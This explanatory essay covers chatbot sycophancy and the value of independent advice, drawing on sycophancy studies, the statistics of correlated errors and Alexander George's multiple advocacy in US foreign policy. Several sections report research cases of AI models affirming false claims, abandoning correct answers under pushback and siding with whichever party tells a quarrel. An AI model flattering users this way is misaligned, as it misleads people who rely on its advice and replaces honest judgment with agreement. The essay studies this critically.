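# A single AI adviser for millions of people and the loss of independent counsel

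## Yes-men, flattering assistants and independent advice

Millions of people now ask chatbots for personal advice, and chatbots tend to agree with whoever is asking. Human advisers have the same weakness, and people have long dealt with it by asking more than one. This is much less certain to work when the advisers are all chatbots, or all the same chatbot.

Suppose a mother goes out for drinks with her coworkers without making dinner, and her fifteen-year-old gets angry. The next day the mother asks three people whether she did anything wrong. Her friend takes her side, as friends usually do. Her sister points out that she used to complain when their own mother did the same thing. A colleague who was there thinks the evening was fine but wonders why nobody left money for a pizza. Meanwhile, the teenager types the story into a chatbot, which replies that the anger is justified. The mother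 has to think about why the three opinions differ, while the teenager gets no hint that anybody might see the quarrel differently. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) includes a similar quarrel as an example from its tests of chatbots, in which the chatbot clears first the teenager and then the mother.

### Why organizations distrust yes-men

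A yes-man is a subordinate who tells a superior what the superior already thinks. A similar term is "sycophant", which the dictionary entries in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describe as someone who praises powerful people insincerely to get something out of them. The economist Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that subjective performance reviews are enough to produce yes-men, even in an organization that hires no flatterers.

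The Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* explains the model in plain terms. A boss needs to know a number, such as the best value for a design parameter. An employee who works hard can produce a good estimate, while the boss has only a rougher one. The boss wants to reward the hard work, but nobody will ever learn the true number, so the boss can judge the report only by how close it comes to the boss's own guess. An employee who has some idea of that guess will shade the report towards it, and the boss never hears part of what the employee found out. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz disagreed, arguing in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and a truthful report. Most people who want advice can't write such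 a contract, so they ask several people instead.

Consulting several advisers works best when they want different things. A head of sales who wants a bigger budget and a head of finance who wants a smaller one may both bend the truth, but in opposite directions, so a chief executive who hears both can use each to check the other, even if neither is especially honest. Advisers are independent when they tend to make errors on different cases, so that one can catch what another misses.

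Advisers have a shared bias when they all lean in the same direction. Suppose every manager in a company gets a bonus if a merger goes through. If the chief executive asks ten of them and averages their answers, the average will favour the merger about as much as a single answer would. Averaging more opinions reduces individual errors but not the shared bias.

### What counts as sycophancy

AI researchers use the word sycophancy for an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or side with the user when the facts or the situation do not warrant it. Unlike the everyday word, their term mostly does not imply a motive. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, treat it purely as a pattern in what models write, because intent cannot be observed in most experiments. They reviewed 70 papers and found the label applied to quite different behaviors. Some concern the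 user's position and others the user as a person, and a model can do either openly or through tone, framing and omission.

The simplest form of sycophancy is agreeing with a false claim. In an example from *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney and the assistant confirms it. An assistant might agree out of ignorance, so *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody has suggested an answer. If a model can work out 18 − 12 on its own but still agrees with a user who believes the result is 5, ignorance doesn't explain the agreement.

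Another form of sycophancy is changing a correct answer when the user objects without giving a reason. When Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviors, this one ranked as the most sycophantic.

The form of flattery that matters most in a quarrel is validation of the user's conduct or self-image. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this social sycophancy, building on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people try to keep up in front of others. A model can protect a user's face by praising them, hedging, or accepting their version of events without question. One user in the paper's data had spent two years pretending to his girlfriend that he was unemployed. OpenAI's GPT-4o replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. The academic tone makes this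 kind of flattery hard to spot. In an experiment described in Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants rated flattering and non-flattering chatbots as equally objective.

A model can do well on one form of sycophancy and badly on another. Ye and colleagues note that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark (a standard test) built on factual pushback, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests personal advice. Researchers also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. In the survey, 94% called it a significant problem, yet their ratings of the same behavior differed widely, most of all for subtle deference towards the user as a person. Anyone claiming that two assistants are equally sycophantic therefore needs to specify which form they mean.

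### When agreement is right

An assistant should agree with a user who says that the capital of Australia is Canberra. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, defines the failure more narrowly as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment that called for correction, qualification or resistance. Its grading procedure first classifies the user's claim (as valid, refuted, contested, a matter of faith or values, and so on) and then assesses the model's response. The study counts strongly challenging a valid claim as a separate error.

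Agreement can be inappropriate for reasons other than factual error. According to *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), it becomes sycophantic when affirming the user replaces independent judgment or needed correction. Politeness, warmth and appropriate sympathy are not sycophantic by themselves.

That rule is reasonable but hard to apply to a quarrel, because there is no authoritative answer to who is right. Cheng and colleagues used verdicts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault. One forum's readers are hardly a moral authority, as Klem and Peters acknowledge, so Cheng and colleagues also built a test that depends less on who is right. They took conflicts in which voters had cleared the poster, had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other party's side, and asked models for a verdict on both versions. A model that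 clears both parties is not applying a consistent standard, whatever its values are.

One weakness of the test is that some of what it measures is probably the ordinary effect of hearing only one side of a story. Each version comes from an interested party, and a sensible person who heard only the mother's account of that evening might clear her too. This makes little difference to the two people in the quarrel, since both still get a verdict in their favor.

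### How developers make an assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but does not yet make it behave like an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. Developers then gather preference data, records of which of two or more answers a human or an AI judge preferred. An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares other models' answers, often using a written list of criteria. Developers commonly use the preference data to train a reward model, which learns to score answers, and then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. When the raters are human, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

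The last stage puts the rater in much the same position as Prendergast's boss. A rater who cannot check an answer has little to grade it against except an opinion they already hold. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how, if raters favor answers that match the user's premise, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and further training against those scores can make the assistant more likely to agree.

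Ratings are only part of the explanation. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of openly available models, from the end of pretraining through to release. They asked multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence suggesting a wrong answer, and measured how far the suggestion shifted the model's probabilities. Models fresh from pretraining already shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. They mostly kept their answers when somebody objected, but every version that had gone through later training dropped its answers after an objection more often than the pretrained model it came from. Models seem to pick up flattery during at least two stages of training, so companies that use similar text or similar ratings could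 end up with similar flattery.

### Two meanings of "one adviser for everyone"

How much people lose when a single model replaces a circle of friends and colleagues depends on what advice the model gives different people and, if they can also consult a second model, on when each model flatters them.

A model may give everyone the same answer. If that answer is wrong about what parents owe a hungry teenager, every household that asks gets the same error, and no neighbor who asked elsewhere can correct it. Still, a mother and her teenager would at least read the same answer and could argue with it together. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) favors having one AI source that represents both sides of a political issue and that everyone trusts, rather than conflicting sources that opposed groups trust separately.

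The model may instead lean towards whoever is asking, and so give opposite answers to opponents. Cheng and colleagues give an example from another household, where a mother told her daughter during an argument about birth control that she was young and stupid and knew nothing. GPT-4o cleared whichever of them told the story, while Gemini faulted the mother both times. The four consumer apps that Klem and Peters tested also cleared both parties in roughly 21% to 45% of conflicts. An assistant that knows more about its user may lean further. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tried, by about seven percentage points on average.

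A model that leans towards each asker gives different verdicts because the askers differ. From a distance, this can look like a healthy variety of opinion, as if each person had asked a different friend. But a verdict that would have been reversed if the other party had asked gives very little evidence of who was right. The same model can also give everybody the same wrong answer to a factual question and still tailor its verdict in a family row.

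### Flattering equally often, or on the same cases

Suppose the teenager is in the wrong, suspects it, and asks a second chatbot. Knowing how often each chatbot flatters its users is not enough to tell whether the second opinion will help.

When two advisers flatter equally often, the value of a second opinion depends on whether they flatter in the same cases. For example, two advisers might each wrongly take the asker's side in 40 of 100 quarrels where the asker is at fault. If the two sets of 40 are independent, both advisers will flatter the asker in about 16 quarrels, and the asker will hear at least one objection in the other 84. If the two sets are identical, the second adviser never objects where the first failed to, and only adds confidence in those cases. In Klem and Peters's test, ChatGPT and DeepSeek cleared both parties in about 45% and 43% of conflicts, but those figures are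 compatible with a great deal of overlap or very little.

Even before considering how the models were built, we can expect some overlap in the advice of two rival companies' chatbots. They have only the teenager's account to go on, and the teenager will probably give both the same one, with the same things left out. The mother's sister knows the family and can fill in what the mother skipped. A friend, as Cheng and colleagues observe, may also weigh how the advice will affect everyone involved, because friends have to go on living among the people they advise about.

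## How shared errors reduce the value of asking several advisers

The classic mathematical argument for asking several people is the jury theorem, which the French philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to yes-or-no questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a defendant is guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes its two assumptions. The first, competence, is that every member of the group is equally likely to be right, and is right more than half the time. The second, independence, is that one member being right makes it neither more nor less likely that another is right. If both hold, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its reliability approaches certainty.

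Three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time are all right in 34.3% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and exactly two are right in another 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, which rises to 92% with eleven such advisers. If the three advisers always give the same answer, they are right 70% of the time, the same as one adviser alone. Real advisers usually fall in between. If three advisers share a single answer in 40% of cases and answer independently in the rest, their error correlation is 0.4 and their majority is right about 75% of the time.

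Competence matters too. If each of three independent advisers is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35% of the time, so asking all three is worse than asking one. An assistant that sides with everyone can have the same problem without seeming incompetent. It is right whenever the asker is, which may be most of the time, but wrong whenever the asker needs correcting.

### The error of an averaged opinion

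Advisers often give an estimate instead of a verdict. A founder might ask several people to score a business plan out of 100. Statisticians commonly measure the error of such an estimate by squaring its distance from the true value and averaging over many cases. Ueda and Nakano worked out in 1996 what this error is for the average of several estimates, and *DICE* (2021), a paper on combining neural networks, gives their formula in full. If all the advisers' errors vary equally widely and every pair of advisers is equally correlated, it simplifies to:

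expected squared error = b² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Here n is the number of advisers. The shared bias, b, is their average error over all cases, so if they overrate plans by ten points on average, b is 10. The variance, σ², measures how widely one adviser's errors scatter around that average. The error correlation, ρ, splits the variance into a part the advisers share, ρσ², and a part personal to each, (1 − ρ)σ². Only the personal part shrinks as the number of advisers grows.

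Suppose b is 10 points and σ is 20. The typical error, the square root of the formula's result, is then as follows:

| Number of advisers | Typical error if errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) | Typical error if ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 points | 22.4 points |
| 3 | 15.3 points | 18.4 points |
| 10 | 11.8 points | 16.9 points |
| Unlimited | 10.0 points | 16.1 points |

With enough independent advisers, the founder can remove all of the error except the ten points of bias. When the correlation between the advisers' errors (ρ) is 0.4, no number of advisers brings the error below 16 points, and the first two extra opinions provide most of the improvement.

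Flattery can enter the formula as bias, when every adviser adds ten points to every plan, or as correlation, when they all overrate plans written in confident prose and underrate dull ones. In the second case, their errors may cancel out over many plans, but the advisers still misjudge the same plans in the same direction. A founder with a single plan can't tell bias from correlation, and a second opinion wouldn't correct either.

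### The effective number of advisers

A more intuitive way to express the damage is to ask how many fully independent advisers would do as well as a given correlated panel. For m independent advisers, the scatter contributes σ²/m to the error. Setting this equal to σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) and solving for m gives:

effective number of advisers = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. If ρ is 0.4, three advisers count as 1.67, ten count as 2.17, and no panel counts as more than 2.5. Replacing one of the three with a fully independent adviser raises the effective number to 2.37, a larger gain than adding seven more of the same kind. The formula also leaves out b, so even a panel with a high effective number keeps its shared bias in full.

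Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. They focused mainly on errors that follow a bell curve, and found the upper bounds "remarkably low". Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used their formula to estimate that nine AI models were worth 2.18 independent ones.

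Hogarth had reached an essentially equivalent result in 1978, which *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, restates. He measured how well a group's average opinion tracks the truth, as a correlation between 0 and 1, and found that the correlation between advisers matters as much as their individual accuracy. Suppose one adviser's opinions correlate 0.6 with the truth. Adding an equally accurate adviser whose opinions correlate 0.8 with the first one's raises the average opinion's correlation with the truth to 0.63. Adding instead a less accurate adviser, at 0.5, whose opinions correlate only 0.3 with the first one's raises it to 0.68.

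Hogarth's correlation is between opinions, though, and opinions can agree because they are right. Broomell and Budescu list correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, and suggest that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. That may be true, but some of this agreement comes from knowledge. Two excellent weather forecasters will nearly always agree, but that does not mean they make nearly all the same mistakes.

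Forecasts at the publisher Time Inc. allow a more direct check because the true values are known. Ashton and Ashton (1985), in *Aggregating Subjective Forecasts*, had 13 executives, managers and sales staff predict how many advertising pages *Time* magazine had sold in each of 14 years. All 13 worked from the same five figures. A single forecaster was off by 10.52% on average. Averaging two forecasts cut the error to 8.89%, averaging five to 7.69%, and averaging all 13 only slightly further, to 7.19%.

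These results fit the formula closely. With no shared bias and an error correlation of 0.42, the formula gives errors of 8.86%, 7.70% and 7.17%, and implies that the 13 forecasters are worth about two independent ones. A smaller correlation plus some shared bias would produce much the same curve, so we can't tell from the fit which of the two limited the group's accuracy. The fit still suggests that 0.4 is realistic for people who do similar jobs and look at the same data.

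Large groups can avoid the ceiling if the correlation between voters falls as the group grows. Pivato (2016), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, credits Ladha with showing in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion about very large groups still holds if the average correlation is small enough. Pivato's more general version requires the average to become small as the population grows. This is plausible when each person listens mainly to a few acquaintances, because two citizens picked at random then share few influences. If all citizens consult the same adviser, any two of them share that influence, and the condition is no longer plausible.

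### Why advisers who never meet still err together

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that advisers who have never spoken to each other are not necessarily independent. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but they may still have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts and methods, or sat in the same overheated room. If one voter gets the answer wrong, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

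The teenager who takes one account of the quarrel to several chatbots creates this kind of link. Suppose the teenager's account points to the right verdict in 70% of such quarrels and the wrong one in the rest. Even an enormous panel of careful advisers who hear only that account will be right about 70% of the time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "the group cannot beat the facts." Dietrich and List, whose 2004 result Pivato describes, likewise showed that a very large population of voters can't be more reliable than the few imperfect sources they all rely on.

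Condorcet's theorem assumes both that the advisers are competent and that their errors are independent, but in realistic cases these assumptions almost never hold together. If we consider a single story that all the advisers hear, their remaining errors may well be independent. But if that story is misleading, most of them will get it wrong, so they are not competent in that case. If we instead consider all stories together, the advisers may be competent on average, but their errors are correlated.

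In the teenager's case, hearing the mother's side would probably help more than hearing from a fourth adviser. In Broomell and Budescu's model, by contrast, an extra judge usually adds more than an extra piece of information. But their judges are unbiased, and differ in how they weigh the information and how often they make mistakes. A one-sided story biases everyone who hears it in the same direction, and adding judges can't remove that bias.

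### How much a flatterer's yes is worth

Suppose a flattering adviser says "you are right" to 90% of people who are right and to 50% of people who are wrong. If 100 people are right and 100 are wrong, 90 + 50 = 140 will hear a yes, and 90 of those 140 are right. For someone who started with even odds, one yes therefore raises the probability of being right to about 64%.

Suppose that three such advisers all say yes. If each errs independently of the others, all three will say yes to about 73 of the 100 people who are right (0.9³) and to only 12 or 13 of the 100 who are wrong (0.5³). Three yeses then raise the probability that the person is right to 85%. If the advisers all err on the same cases, the second and third repeat the first, and the probability stays at 64%. If they give one shared answer in 40% of cases and answer independently in the rest, it rises to 74%.

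A single no is stronger evidence than a single yes. The adviser says no to 10 of the 100 people who are right and to 50 of the 100 who are wrong, so someone who hears a no is 83% likely to be wrong. Political scientists have made a similar argument about biased advisers. In *When biased advice is a good thing* (1998), Myers follows a 1985 model by Calvert and argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to a policy's dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's recommendation cannot.

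A majority vote is therefore a poor way to combine the opinions of flatterers. If two of the three independent advisers say yes and one says no, the probability that the asker is right is only 39%, because these advisers say yes so easily that two yeses don't make up for one no.

Asking several independent flatterers is useful mainly because it gives a person more chances to hear an objection. Someone who is in the wrong will hear at least one objection from three independent advisers 87.5% of the time, but only 50% if the three always agree. However, about 27% of people who are in the right will also hear an objection from three independent advisers, compared with 10% if they ask only one. A sensible person would treat a lone objection as a reason to look at the quarrel again, not as proof that they are wrong.

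### When a million people share one adviser

Correlation also matters when many people have only one adviser each. Suppose a million tenants want to know how much notice they must give, and each asks a separate adviser who is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 100,000 tenants will be misled, with a standard deviation of 300 (the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.9). If the tenants all ask one such adviser and get the same answer, there is a 90% chance that nobody is misled and a 10% chance that everybody is.

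Each tenant faces the same 10% risk whether the advisers are separate or shared, and the expected number of misled tenants is 100,000 in both cases. But errors are easier to discover when the advisers are separate, because a misled tenant who compares notes with the neighbors will find that about nine out of ten have a different answer. If they all use the same adviser, the neighbors will have the same wrong answer and will confirm the mistake.

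A correlation between advisers' errors that would hardly matter to someone with three advisers can matter a great deal to a society with a million. If the correlation is just 0.01, a million separate advisers count as only about 100 independent ones, and the "give or take" grows from 300 to about 30,000.

Personal quarrels vary more than questions of tenancy law, so one adviser's flattery would rarely mislead everyone at once. Its errors would cluster by type of story. For example, if the adviser tends to believe people too readily when they describe themselves as exhausted, it will mislead those people in every household but may advise others well.

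The same arithmetic applies to one person who faces many decision makers. Suppose 20 firms each interview a quarter of the applicants for similar jobs. If they choose independently and at random, only 0.3% of applicants will get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated such a market with real résumés, in which each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen AI model. Around 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of the difference may be justified, because competent recruiters would also agree to reject an applicant who plainly doesn't suit the job, and the random baseline ignores merit.

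### When correlation does no harm

A shared bias does little damage if people know its size. A founder who knows that every adviser scores every plan ten points too high can subtract ten points from the average. Sharing the bias even helps, because one correction works for all the advisers. But the founder can learn the size of the bias only from a record of past scores and how those plans turned out, and the bias has to stay the same from plan to plan. People who want advice about a family quarrel rarely have such a record.

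When flattery varies from case to case, knowing about the bias keeps the asker from trusting a yes too much, but the asker still can't tell whether a particular yes was deserved. The 64% in the flattery example already assumes that the asker knows the adviser's habits and discounts the yes accordingly. To discount several advisers correctly, the asker also needs to know how far their lapses overlap, and people often fail to allow for that overlap.

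Correlation is also harmless when advisers agree because they are right. Two working calculators give the same answers, and replacing one with a calculator that makes mistakes would not help. A common influence can even help a group. Pivato notes that Estlund showed in 1994 that a majority vote can, under certain conditions, be more reliable when voters follow opinion leaders.

In rare cases advisers' errors are negatively correlated, so one adviser tends to be too high when another is too low. Three advisers with a correlation of −0.2 count as five independent ones. Opposite biases also help, because b in the formula is the average of the advisers' individual biases. If one adviser adds ten points to every plan and another takes ten off, their average has no bias. Asking the heads of both sales and finance about a budget can help for this reason, although their biases will seldom cancel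 exactly.

### When diversity costs accuracy

An adviser who differs from the others may be worse. Suppose one adviser is right 90% of the time, and the asker adds two independent advisers who are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote among the three is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker advisers can outvote the strong one, so the asker would do better to ignore the weaker two.

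Researchers who combine machine-learning models face the same choice. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) showed that the squared error of an averaged estimate equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their estimates around that average. More disagreement does not always improve the estimate, because the members' own errors may also grow. Suppose that a plan deserves 50 points and two advisers give it 55 and 57. Replacing the second adviser with one who gives it 85 increases the spread, but the error of the average grows from 6 points to 20. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extends this analysis to many other measures of error and concludes that diversity is something to balance against accuracy, not to maximize. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the paper reports that the effect of diversity depends on what the correct answers are.

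Low correlation between advisers' answers can also be a sign of carelessness. In Broomell and Budescu's model, judges agree less when each makes more random errors, so an adviser who answered by tossing a coin would look independent. To be useful, an adviser has to be knowledgeable as well as different from the others.

Someone who could identify the best adviser in advance might not need a panel. At Time Inc., the best single forecaster was off by 3.85%, much less than the average of all 13 forecasts, while the worst was off by more than 20%. Ashton and Ashton tested whether anyone could have identified the better forecasters beforehand. Giving more weight to people of higher rank in the company made the combined forecast worse than a plain average. The combined forecast improved when more weight went to the people an experienced executive expected to do well, and its error fell below 6%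 once enough forecasters were included. Without such knowledge, the plain average of all 13 was good protection against picking the wrong person.

The calculations so far treat advisers' errors as fixed, but human advisers may change what they report depending on who else is consulted. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a politically aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do best to consult that adviser alone, because also consulting the aligned one would make the informed adviser less truthful.

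The direction of the advisers' biases matters even more in *A model of expertise* (2001), an economic model in which a decision maker consults two experts one after the other. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting the second is never worthwhile. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and the decision maker may learn everything the experts know if they can also rebut each other. The model assumes that experts deliberately slant their reports to influence the decision. Rival officials who want different policies often do this, but a chatbot that flatters out of habit may not respond to an opponent in the same way.

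## Multiple advocacy in government decisions

Governments have many rival officials, who have good reason to expose the slant in each other's advice. In 1972, the American political scientist Alexander George proposed using this rivalry in a system he called multiple advocacy. Before deciding, a leader hears competing advocates who have comparable resources. The advocates believe in the options they defend, unlike a devil's advocate, who is assigned to argue against the group.

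### What the leader has to arrange

George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, gave the executive three tasks. The first is to make sure that somebody argues for each option worth considering, which may mean bringing in an outsider if nobody in the organization favors it. The second is to make up for differences in the resources that advocates bring to the debate. The third is to have somebody watch for malfunctions in the process and correct them before they distort the decision. George gave that job to the president's special assistant for national security affairs, now usually called the national security adviser, and named the role the "custodian".

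*Presidential Decision Making* (Pfiffner, 2005) explains George's view that a president who hires people who disagree will not necessarily hear an effective case for each alternative. Advisers also need resources to argue effectively, among which George counted access to the president, the president's trust, responsibility for carrying out the policy, and allies in Congress or the press. The officials who have most of these are not necessarily the best informed, so power can matter more than knowledge in an unmanaged debate.

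An option can lack an advocate even when it has quiet supporters. The foreign-policy scholar I. M. Destler, whom George cites, described how this happened with proposals to give up American biological weapons. Nobody outside the Army was keen to keep the weapons, and even there the demand came mostly from specialists in them. Yet the question never reached the president, because recommending a change would have hurt the secretary of defense or the secretary of state politically, and neither was willing to do it. Destler credited President Nixon's system of formal policy studies with an important part in Nixon's decision to renounce the weapons.

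### How the process goes wrong

George identified nine malfunctions by studying cases in which a president had to decide whether to commit, intervene or escalate. One malfunction is the president's dependence on a single channel of information. When a revolt broke out in the Dominican Republic in April 1965, President Johnson relied heavily on reports from the American embassy. According to George, Washington did not deliberately seek another source until April 29, when it sent the former ambassador John Bartlow Martin. Johnson had already decided to intervene openly by then. Another adviser in Washington reading the same cables would have added little. Johnson needed someone with separate information from the island who could check the embassy's account before the troops landed.

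In another malfunction, the president and the advisers agree too readily on what the problem is. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, President Truman and his advisers quickly saw the attack as a repeat of the aggression of the 1930s. Once they had defined it that way, resistance seemed like the only option.

Advisers may also share a worry that none of them takes to the president. In early November 1950, American forces under General MacArthur were advancing through North Korea, and officials in Washington feared that China would intervene. Secretary of State Dean Acheson considered whether MacArthur needed new orders but did not seek them. Then the Chinese forces broke off contact and the fear faded. By November 21, Acheson thought that MacArthur should have a chance to try his planned offensive, and China attacked in full force a few days later. Acheson and the Army's chief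 of staff later qualified this account, so it is uncertain how close Washington came to changing the orders. But the worry was widespread, and no one was willing to press it on Truman.

A plan can also reach the president when only its advocates have examined its assumptions. Before the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba in 1961, the CIA officials who planned the operation were also largely responsible for judging its chances. Two of George's students later used the psychologist Norman Maier's rules for leading a group discussion to compare how President Kennedy handled that decision and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They found that Kennedy broke most of the rules in 1961 and followed them in 1962.

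Finally, advisers may settle their differences among themselves and bring the president a unanimous recommendation. The Federation of American Scientists' *The National Security Council's Decision-Making Process* (2013) criticizes the council's emphasis on consensus for this reason, and suggests requiring that the president receive several distinct options. Requiring a certain number of options would not be enough, because officials can present the one they prefer alongside "straw man" alternatives that nobody would choose.

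A leader can sometimes catch what a consensus has missed. Defense One (2022) reports that President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described smart, knowledgeable people agreeing on a recommendation after several layers of review, only for Biden to question a premise they had not really examined. Sullivan offered this as evidence that the process worked, but it also shows that many reviewers can overlook the same thing. George doubted that a chief decision maker could adequately play the outsider who asks naive questions. That role matters because experts often have a tacit agreement not to challenge each other's expertise, as the political scientist Victor Thompson observed.

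### Eisenhower in 1954 and Johnson in 1965

George and later scholars often compared two decisions about war in Indochina. In 1954, communist forces were besieging a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, and Admiral Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed American air strikes to relieve it. General Ridgway, who headed the Army, strongly opposed intervention and commissioned a detailed study to support his position. President Eisenhower decided against intervening. He said the only way he knew to be sure he had done his best was to bring together the people responsible, with their different viewpoints, and "listen to them debate".

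George considered the advocacy in this case unusually vigorous and effective, but he acknowledged weaknesses. Ridgway seems to have formally submitted his study only after Eisenhower had decided, although people knew he was preparing it. George also conceded that none of the participants had an adequate analytical basis for what they said. Eisenhower therefore heard both sides but did not get good information about either.

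Johnson also heard opposition when he escalated the war in Vietnam. George Ball, the undersecretary of state, argued against escalation, and his colleagues came to treat him as a devil's advocate even though the views were his own. Vice President Humphrey reportedly tried to prevent the bombing of North Vietnam in February 1965. According to Townsend Hoopes, a former Air Force official whom George quotes, the White House received Humphrey's views coldly and shut him out of its inner councils for months. Other doubters could easily see the risk of speaking up. According to Pfiffner, CIA director John McCone had recorded that Johnson wanted "no more divisions of opinion, no more bickering".

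Ball and Humphrey had already dissented, so Johnson mainly lacked an advocate with enough staff and standing to develop an alternative to bombing. That advocate could have worked out how the United States might negotiate or withdraw, estimated the drawbacks, and made the supporters of bombing defend their assumptions against that plan. The advocate would also have needed protection from punishment, as Humphrey's treatment shows.

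We can't be sure that a stronger advocate would have changed the decision. One former official, James Thomson, claimed that the advisers settled on bombing even though Johnson had asked for all the options. Other sources say that Johnson had made it clear more than once that he did not intend to lose South Vietnam. If so, his advisers were like Prendergast's employees, who shade their reports towards what the boss already believes. According to *Foreign-Policy Advising* (Haney, 2005), the presidential scholars John Burke and Fred Greenstein compared Eisenhower's decision with Johnson's and concluded that the president's personal style and the political climate mattered, as well as how the advisers were organized.

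### Destler's objections to the custodian

George wanted the custodian to run the debate without taking part in it. The custodian should not also advise on policy, defend existing policies in public, protect the president's personal power or carry out decisions, because each of these roles would give the custodian a stake in the result.

One episode from Johnson's presidency illustrates the danger. Some officials were pressing Johnson to support the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several countries, when his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, intervened. One account that George cites describes Bundy as neutral and trying to keep the president's options open, while others describe him as a secret opponent of the fleet who had waited for the right time to act. If historians can't tell which he was, the officials on the losing side had little reason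 to believe he had treated them fairly.

Destler (1972) objected that George had defined the custodian's role carefully but said little about how anyone would get the leverage to perform it. George had cited Robert Cutler, who held the post under Eisenhower, as an example of a well-defined role. Destler replied that Cutler seemed to have had far less influence than the role would require. To get that influence, the custodian would presumably have to be close to the president and trusted by him, but a president is likely to ask such a person for an opinion.

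Destler also worried about what happens after the debate. Officials do not always carry out a presidential order, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, complained of spending considerable time making sure they did. Destler also quoted Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen, who observed that a president who chooses between conflicting advice also chooses between advisers, and will be slow to overrule a Cabinet officer whose pride or prestige is at stake. An open debate can make the president more reluctant, because everyone sees whose advice was rejected.

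George published a rejoinder to Destler's comment in the same issue of *The American Political Science Review* (1972). In his original article, he had proposed that the president clearly assign responsibility for the process to the custodian. That gives the custodian authority as long as the president wants a real debate, but Destler's objection still applies when the president loses interest.

Later practice has mostly not followed George's separation of roles. *The Role of the National Security Adviser* (2019) notes that holders of the post since Kennedy's time have both managed the process and advised on substance. Daalder and Destler (2009), in *In the Shadow of the Oval Office*, describe the resulting strain on the adviser, who has to counsel the president in confidence while keeping a reputation as an honest broker among officials who disagree. From 1973 to 1975, Kissinger was both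 national security adviser and secretary of state, so he had to judge fairly between his own department and its rivals. Pfiffner is less strict than George and accepts that a broker may give advice as long as it does not unfairly undermine others' recommendations. He warns that if colleagues stop trusting the broker, they will find their own back channels to the president.

### What later tests found

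In *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, the political scientist Alexander Moens tested the system on the first two years of Jimmy Carter's presidency, which came close to George's design. He studied four issues: proposals for deep cuts in nuclear arms, a war in the Horn of Africa, the normalization of relations with China, and the fall of the Shah of Iran. He found the basic principles sound but challenged several details.

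Moens's most important finding was that the system does not produce multiple options when the advisers' opinions are close together, even if each adviser gets a fair hearing. He argued that the custodian can then improve the process by joining the debate, which George had ruled out. He also thought that George need not have been so strict about diplomacy and public speaking. *Foreign Policy Under Carter* (Moens, 1990) traces how Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, changed from a broker into an advocate. In Moens's judgment, though, the system broke down because the custodian disregarded the free flow of information and open participation, not simply because he had opinions. Four cases from one administration can't settle the matter, and Moens called for more studies.

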